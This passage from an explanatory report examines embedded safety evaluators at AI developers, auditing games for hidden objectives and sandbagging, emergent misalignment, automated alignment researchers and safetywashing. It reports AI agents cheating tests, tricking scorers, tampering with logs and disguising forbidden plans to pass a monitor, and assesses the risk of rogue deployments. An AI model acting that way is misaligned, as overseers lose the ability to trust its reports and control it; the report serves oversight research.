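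The EU's AI Act will place similar duties on organisations that use AI for purposes such as hiring or lending. They will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep logs. Some advocates would go further and base staffing on the number of people affected. A tool that affects fewer than a thousand people a week would need one part-time owner with the power to switch it off, while a service that affects more than a million would need separate owners, testers and auditors, as at a bank.

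Few organisations seem ready for this. In a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals by the IAPP, a professional association, and the software company Credo AI, about 77 per cent of organisations were working on AI governance. Roughly half of the people doing that work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments, and may not have known how to test an agent. In another survey, by the communications company Sinch, 74 per cent of organisations using AI agents to talk to customers had already shut down or withdrawn one, as had 81 per cent of those with the most mature controls. Advocates think better-run organisations notice more failures, which is plausible, but those organisations may also use more agents or give them harder work.

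Advocates also argue that the shortage is of funded jobs rather than people, because training programmes for safety researchers turn away most applicants. MATS, one of the best known, accepts roughly 4 to 7 per cent. This low acceptance rate shows that many people are interested, but applicants rejected by a research programme may not be able to run safety at a hospital.

The main problem with relying on customers for safety is that they can't control some of the worst dangers. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing and involved no customer. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, even excellent safety staff at the banks that use the model will not stop that person. The developer has to keep the ability out of the model or restrict access to it. Airlines faced a similar problem in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Their safety departments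 could not make up for flight-control software that Boeing had designed badly and had not properly explained to pilots.

This reply holds for catastrophes that begin at a developer or need only one malicious user. It is a weak answer to the case for safety staff who can catch an unfair loan decision or an agent with too many permissions, and those failures are likely to be far more common. The two kinds of work also call for somewhat different people. A researcher who studies how frontier models work internally would waste much of her training at a bank, but a security engineer who knows how agents fail might do more good as the first one at a hospital than as one of many at Anthropic.

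## Independent assessors working inside the developers

People who favour embedded assessors think that outsiders see too little and that employees depend too much on the company. They hope that people who work inside the company for another employer can avoid both problems. Anthropic admitted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the field had no standards for what these assessors should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying them. Within two months, Anthropic and OpenAI had each answered those questions in their own way.

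### Why put outsiders inside

The idea got its biggest push on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed that each developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept to its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. The later steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide, depend on others agreeing.

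Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Suppose two developers agree to limit how much of their research AI systems do unsupervised. Each would gain by cheating, and neither can read the other's logs. If an evaluator at each company can read that company's logs, each developer has less reason to suspect the other and speed up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that such evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

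He also cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic later said that a big bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators place examiners inside the bank to catch dangerous bets early. Anthropic conceded that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank.

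*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, had made a more general case for independent assessment. It argued that the public could never judge developers' claims from published information alone, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposed that independent auditors with deep, secure access verify developers' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with relevant standards. It set out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Most of the assessments developers tried in 2026 belong near the bottom of that scale, because they lasted for weeks or months and the developer chose what the auditor saw.

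Some evidence suggests that access changes outsiders' minds. In the autumn METR finished a long investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with wide uncertainty, and that AI doing research probably explained most of the increase. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra read the report alongside Anthropic's safety framework and thought the company had already crossed the framework's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. This is close to the work Amodei described, because an outsider was applying a company's own rule to evidence from inside the company.

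### The terms tried in 2026

The arrangements of 2026 ranged from a questionnaire-like exercise with four companies to desks in Anthropic's offices. The exercise was the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). During the summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI twice. The first visit led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face attack. On the second, they tested OpenAI's monitoring, on terms described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In October, METR began working at Anthropic on terms described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's scheme with four organisations followed in November.

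| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | One-month assessment window | Best internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information on their use and monitoring | Company staff helped METR work out the process | No company approval of the report, but approval of each private fact |
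| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days in total | Evidence of the agents' behaviour, mostly from one week in July | Work on OpenAI's premises, with a technical contact | OpenAI could redact |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Two people, three weeks | Internal code and documents, on devices that stayed on site | Some technical staff, with an escort | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact |
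| METR at Anthropic | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Staff may share information as with a colleague | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Material on four agreed claims | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
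| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Alignment tests, their results and selected models | Researchers who can explain the tests | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

In its pilot, METR examined whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by what harmful actions the agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed (opportunity). METR concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected the situation to worsen within months.

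Each company first got a private report and decided which of its private facts METR could use. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies saw a week before publication but had no right to approve. In some earlier arrangements, METR had needed the company's approval.

Any company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, as long as it left before approving any private information for publication. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn unnoticed, and readers can't tell whether the four participants named in the public report were the only ones. METR acknowledged this and some subtler pressures. It depends on good relations with the companies, so it contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and did not need for its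 main conclusions. One reader commented under the report that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation.

Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the Hugging Face investigation, went further and argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove material, refuse access next time or stop giving the evaluators free use of its models. That goes too far, since the report included findings that embarrassed OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer and tried to tamper with logs. Dependence on a company evidently doesn't prevent embarrassing findings, but it could still affect which findings an evaluator fights to keep,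 and readers can't see those decisions.

Redactions do less damage when the assessor can tell readers about them. In the Hugging Face report, METR said the text noted every redaction by OpenAI that was important to METR's conclusions. In the monitoring exercise, the two nonprofits could not announce individual redactions, and the public got only a summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but CNA notes that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. METR did tell readers about the redactions in its report on research at Anthropic. thezvi relays METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, and says the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the missing parts. Those bottlenecks help determine whether research will keep speeding up,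 so the public had to rely on METR's judgment on one of the most important points.

Developers have reasons for secrecy beyond avoiding embarrassment. An assessor who worked at OpenAI in the summer and Anthropic in the autumn could carry valuable ideas from one to the other, even by accident. An assessor's own computers are also a target. METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes it lost nothing sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to seal off the embedded team. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material.

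The embedded team also cannot normally see the design of Anthropic's models, though the company says it tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. A new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken chain-of-thought monitoring. METR would then depend on somebody at Anthropic to tell it about the change.

CNA reported that both companies had sought considerable control over publication, and that Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. Anthropic is now creating three tiers of assessors. Those in the first investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject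 to redactions. METR is in the third tier, where assessors have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

Even the best of these arrangements is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier developer, while large banks get whole teams of examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He is probably right that they will miss things, although METR can choose what to look at first.

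### "Employee-like access" at OpenAI

The scheme that OpenAI announced on 16 November disappointed many of the people who had welcomed Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's commitment.

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can see relevant code, data, training attempts and their rewards, and can question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad.

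OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an engineer who is not on the list emails Apollo about a worrying result, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss it in substance, so OpenAI learns that she made contact. Apollo cannot publish what an approved employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule guards against publishing rumors, but many of the things an assessor most needs to hear start as rumors. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

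None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, republished by Boise State Public Radio, quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. She thinks interviews are important because employees tell assessors what they have missed.

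METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment that would include internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI agreed to a narrower study of its largest reinforcement learning run, within which METR can set its own priorities, and agreed in principle to a second test of its monitoring. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first purpose Amodei gave for embedded evaluators.

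Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in October. One, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why the auditors were negotiating for access that Altman had already publicly promised. Another, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

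OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that the company expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and ask the company to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for judging important safety claims.

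A narrow assessment can be a good one. Apollo's four claims are specific enough to be proven false, and a team with four months and the right data may learn more about them than a team with open-ended access. OpenAI and Transluce hope to follow their first six weeks with about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would learn how test results affect decisions to release models.

But a list of agreed questions leaves out problems OpenAI hasn't thought of, and the Hugging Face attack surprised the company. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse for keeping assessors off Slack when Altman had promised access like an employee's. Anthropic had no standards to follow either, yet a month earlier it had given METR roughly the same access as its own risk teams.

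### Who chooses the assessors and who pays them

Anthropic announced on 18 September that it had chosen Accenture. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the researchers set three minimum conditions: a developer should not own or govern its evaluator, the two should have no other significant business together, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds.

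These conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator a fixed fee. Accenture has difficulty with the second condition. Tom's Guide reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture is large enough to do without Anthropic's evaluation fees, but a damning report on Claude would hurt a product it hopes to profit from. Anthropic said in October that evaluators should have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Whether Accenture meets that test depends on how much the joint business matters to it.

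Anthropic defended paying Accenture directly by saying the work was urgent, but said that in the long run the money should come from governments or a shared pool. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive. Accenture will work for other developers and Anthropic will use other evaluators, which should make each less dependent on the other. By mid-October, Accenture had less access and weaker publication rights than METR, which Anthropic doesn't pay.

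METR is stricter about money. It is funded by donations, and its donation page says it cannot accept any made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. The companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing donations cannot remove personal ties, because the field is so small that many of the people qualified to examine a frontier model will have friends who helped build it.

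The question also arises at OpenAI, where Goodfire's findings are mainly for the company's own researchers. thezvi thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money shows some independence, but an assessor that OpenAI might still buy one day has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

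Developers have so far chosen their own assessors, regardless of who pays for the work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. If only METR has the skill and standing to do this work at every developer, and one company stops trusting METR, the public could lose most of its information about that company.

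### Nuclear inspectors and Boeing's engineers

Two older American industries show how much appointment and pay can matter.

Since the late 1970s, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each site. Its rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee. The owner may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors normally stay at a plant for no more than seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

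The industry pays for most of this through fees to the NRC, but the plant an inspector works in did not choose her, cannot dismiss her and does not set her salary. If she finds something dangerous, the NRC can order the reactor to shut down.

Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were working at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate a cavity through the reactor vessel's thick steel lid. When workers discovered it in 2002, only a thin steel lining was holding back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection, largely to spare its owner the cost. Independent inspectors can still miss a problem, and the agency behind them can still be too lenient.

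Aviation shows what can happen when the company has more control over the assessors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to certify parts on its behalf. Boeing had long paid these engineers, but the FAA used to appoint them and deal with them directly. In 2009, Boeing adopted a system under which it selected the engineers itself and they reported to its managers.

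The Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA had the access and expertise they needed. But in a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The investigators also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when new flight-control software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the authorised engineers knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that they had told the FAA. The same software later forced down the noses of two 737 MAX aircraft, which crashed, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the engineers individually and made it illegal to interfere with their work.

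Apollo's researchers at OpenAI are in a better position than Boeing's engineers were. Apollo pays and promotes them, and they are allowed to publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes. But OpenAI chose Apollo, approves the staff Apollo talks to and can decline to invite it back. METR's team at Anthropic is closer to the nuclear inspectors in its access and pay, but it has no regulator to back it. If Anthropic continued a training run that METR had told it was unsafe, METR could publish its objection but could not stop the run.

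On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed American legislation that would include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Such a law could copy the NRC by charging every developer a fee and having an agency assign the assessors. It would also have to specify what the agency may do when an assessor finds something dangerous and the company disagrees. In September the companies promised outside auditors under a White House accord, but the accord is voluntary, so for now they can end these arrangements whenever their agreements allow.

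## Whether safety research advances faster alongside capabilities research

Supporters of integration claim that safety research goes faster when researchers work beside the people who build frontier models. This is a bigger promise than embedded assessment, which mostly checks what a developer has already done. Whether they are right depends on how much access to models and staff speeds up the research, how much sooner developers use the results, and how much the same work speeds up capabilities. The last effect, called spillover, matters because faster capabilities progress leaves less time to make AI safe.

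Nobody seems to have tested this directly by randomly assigning similar researchers to developers and outside organisations and comparing their achievements a few years later. The evidence comes from smaller experiments and the history of a few methods.

### Auditing games

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The objective was to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even when that made the answers worse. For example, the model's training text included the claim that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

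Three of the teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and failed to find the objective.

This result is what one would expect if access matters, but with only four teams, differences in skill could also explain it. The winning teams had both the model's internal workings and its training data, so it is unclear which helped more. An outside team with the same files could have played the same game, so the result is better evidence that access helps than that working for the developer does.

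*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, in which investigators looked for models that hid their abilities. They classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once they could also train the models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them repeat the search thousands of times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, finished each search with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

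With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58 per cent by using a second model to write many different texts for the suspect model to continue, without looking inside the suspect model. Tools that did look inside were less useful. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but one tool intended to push models towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3 per cent. The investigator sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence that a tool had produced.

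These results seem to contradict those of the 2025 game, but none of the tools in *AuditBench* let the investigator search the training data, which may have been the winning teams' biggest advantage. A human expert may also make better use of interpretability tools than a small AI model does. Even the best tool required having the suspect model continue raw text, a feature developers do not always give their customers.

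*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides an evaluator's access into access to the model, information about it, and time. Outside evaluators who negotiate only for better access to the model may be neglecting the information, which could be more useful.

None of these experiments tested access to staff. Most of the people who report that expert colleagues and plentiful computing power help them chose to work at developers, so their reports are weak evidence of how much faster the average safety researcher would work at one. Some of them also complain of pressure to use in-house software when free alternatives are better, and companies have not always given safety teams the promised computing power.

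### An outside discovery and the developers' follow-up

In February 2025 a group outside the developers, led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans of the nonprofit Truthful AI, discovered emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected. But it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should rule over people. It did so about a fifth of the time on a set of selected questions.

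The group could discover this without working at OpenAI because OpenAI sells fine-tuning to its customers, but they still needed OpenAI to have built GPT-4o. Safety research can thus depend on progress in capabilities even when safety and capabilities researchers don't work at the same company.

Four months later, OpenAI's staff ran experiments that the company's customers could not. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a model on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training it on insecure code. The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. They also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. This caused misalignment too, but the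 version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it.

To find out why the bad training made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many features that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then found the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. One was active when the model imitated toxic characters. Strengthening that feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. Further training on only about 200 good examples also removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

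OpenAI's access made this work possible on GPT-4o. But in the same month, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, reported a similar internal cause in small open models that anyone can download. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) later reproduced the effect in several models, which gave misaligned answers 16.67 to 35 per cent of the time. Across those models, the bad training strengthened features related to sarcasm, manipulation and role play, and weakened features related to refusing requests and responding to people in crisis. The main advantage of working at OpenAI was apparently the ability to confirm the explanation in a frontier model and in unreleased versions of it.

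The discovery also shows that developers can adopt outside ideas quickly. Betley's group had noticed that the model did not turn malicious if the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat in its real programming exercises could become broadly misaligned, and that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the misalignment. Anthropic said it had begun using this technique to train Claude. It took about nine months for the outside group's observation to reach a developer's training process, though the change was only a few sentences in a prompt and cost almost nothing.

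### Automated alignment researchers

Early access to new models is worth more if the models can do safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests whether they can, using ten problems that researchers already know how to measure. The problems include deception, obedience to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

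For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The copies shared their results on a forum and used each other's findings to choose what to try next. Chen and colleagues did not let the copies use answers from a stronger model, and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

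The top method for each of the ten problems also improved the model's score on a test the copies had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people who had each published on at least one of the problems spent up to eight hours developing a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour, and each person cost $150.

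Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not improve them, while the automated researchers tried roughly 150 methods for a problem and kept the best. Selecting the best of so many attempts makes anyone's results look more impressive. In a fairer test, the automated researchers were given the human ideas as starting points. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the automated researchers chose their own direction. For problems this easy to measure, experienced researchers' suggestions seem to have added little.

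Most of this research could have been done outside an AGI developer. The code is public, the small models are open, and anyone can pay to use Opus 4.8. A university could repeat the experiment for much less than a researcher's annual salary. Insiders would have a large advantage only if their unreleased models were much better at research than the models on sale, which could well happen if progress becomes very fast.

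Chen and colleagues did need Anthropic's permission for one part, in which they had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to 65 per cent on an automated audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The scores are close given how little data Sonnet 5 used, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it chose its data using results from the same audit. The experiment also covered only the ten known problems, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

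Automated researchers need supervision as well. A monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. They usually resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported as a success.

There was also weak evidence that sharing results speeds up research. When the copies working on sycophancy could not read one another's results, the share of the problem they solved fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. However, each figure comes from a single run, and software agents on a forum are a poor model for engineers in an office.

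Even if this approach succeeds, it could favour capabilities. An automated researcher improves fastest when it can try hundreds of ideas and quickly learn which ones worked. Chen and colleagues point out that more serious alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test would be slow and expensive. Feedback on capabilities is easier to get, so safety could fall further behind.

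### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is the best example of safety and capabilities research helping each other, and it is also the example people most often give of safety work that brought dangerous AI closer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a way to train systems on goals that are hard to write as a formula. It is hard to define a good backflip for a simulated robot this way, but a person can easily watch two short clips and choose the better attempt. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, used such choices to train a reward model, which then scored the robot's attempts. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 human judgements.

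A reward model gives each attempt a number, r. In the standard version, the predicted probability that a person will prefer attempt A to attempt B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the two attempts have the same score, the predicted probability that a person prefers attempt A is 50 per cent. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. A second round of training then teaches the robot, or the language model, to produce attempts that score highly.

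Christiano was mainly interested in harder problems, such as how people could supervise an AI whose work they could not fully evaluate, but he thought researchers had to get the basic method working first. He hoped to have it working on language by the first half of 2018, but a prototype on an older kind of language model was not promising enough to expand. A larger team at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project with a language model in 2019 and then improved the method by training models to summarise text. Some members of the team began adapting it for products.

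OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022. To make it, people first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which it used to improve GPT-3 by reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, that November.

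OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback is good evidence for joint development. The safety researchers needed language models that only a few companies could build, and the company needed a way to make its models follow instructions. But even with the method's inventors on staff, OpenAI took more than four years to get from the first paper to a product. Part of that time was spent waiting for better models, and moving more safety researchers into OpenAI would not have shortened that wait.

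The method seems to have spread through people as well as papers. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, moved to DeepMind and helped build Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with human feedback and described in 2022. Other researchers took their experience from OpenAI to Anthropic. So a developer may adopt a complicated method sooner if it employs someone who has already made the method work elsewhere.

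How much RLHF sped up capabilities is much harder to settle. In a 2023 post defending his work, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during that period, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. A commenter thought the effect was far larger, arguing that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF.

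Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have been about as successful if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He thought it succeeded mainly because it was easy for the public to use and most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He also thought John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety work.

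If that last argument is right and other people would soon have invented RLHF, the safety researchers did little harm by inventing it first, but they also did less good than they hoped. The commenter similarly complained that supporters of RLHF research had claimed both that it would probably not happen without them and that others would have done it anyway. Whether the work was worthwhile depends on how much earlier it arrived and how researchers used the extra time. If RLHF came a year early, it might have been worthwhile if safety researchers spent that year studying its weaknesses, but probably not if they mostly spent it helping to improve chatbots.

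RLHF is probably a poor guide to the spillover from other safety research, because few other safety methods make a product so much more attractive.

### Safety tests and general ability

RLHF makes models both more helpful and better behaved, so progress in capabilities is easy to mistake for progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often the field's own tests lead to this mistake. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

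Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test results that best captures the differences between models, and this combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means there is no relationship, and −1 means the order is reversed, so the most capable model is the least safe. They treated anything below 0.4 as low.

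| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
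| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked general capability, so a company could improve them just by training a bigger model. But more capable models scored as less safe on sycophancy and weapons-relevant knowledge. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater scale will not solve.

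How closely a safety test's results correlate with capabilities can depend as much on how the test is scored as on what it tests. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, one common measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of only 0.20, because the first also rewards a model for getting more answers right.

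These correlations show that capable models tend to do well on some safety tests, but not that safety research made those models capable. A safety method could also raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making it better at mathematics. To measure spillover, researchers would have to compare a model's abilities before and after applying a safety method, then estimate how much any improvement helped the developer. Chen and colleagues measured abilities before and after training, but they were checking for losses rather than gains.

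The study also left out interpretability and the detection of hidden triggers in models, because those fields had no well-established tests. Developers' safety teams do a lot of work on interpretability, so "around half" describes the available tests and doesn't measure how much safety research is really capabilities work.

Later tests have given mixed results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four tests of agents' safety. In one of these, R-Judge, models judge whether the record of an agent's actions shows something unsafe. Scores on a standard knowledge test had a correlation of 0.71 with how well models judged safe and unsafe records overall, but only 0.16 with how often they recognised safe records as safe. More knowledgeable models tended to do worse on a separate measure of whether models avoided blackmail and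 leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44.

Their work is exploratory, but it shows that correlations from small samples can be unreliable. The correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models and fell to 0.16 after they tested more. Ren's sample of 26 chat models is larger, but some of those correlations could also change considerably with a different selection of models.

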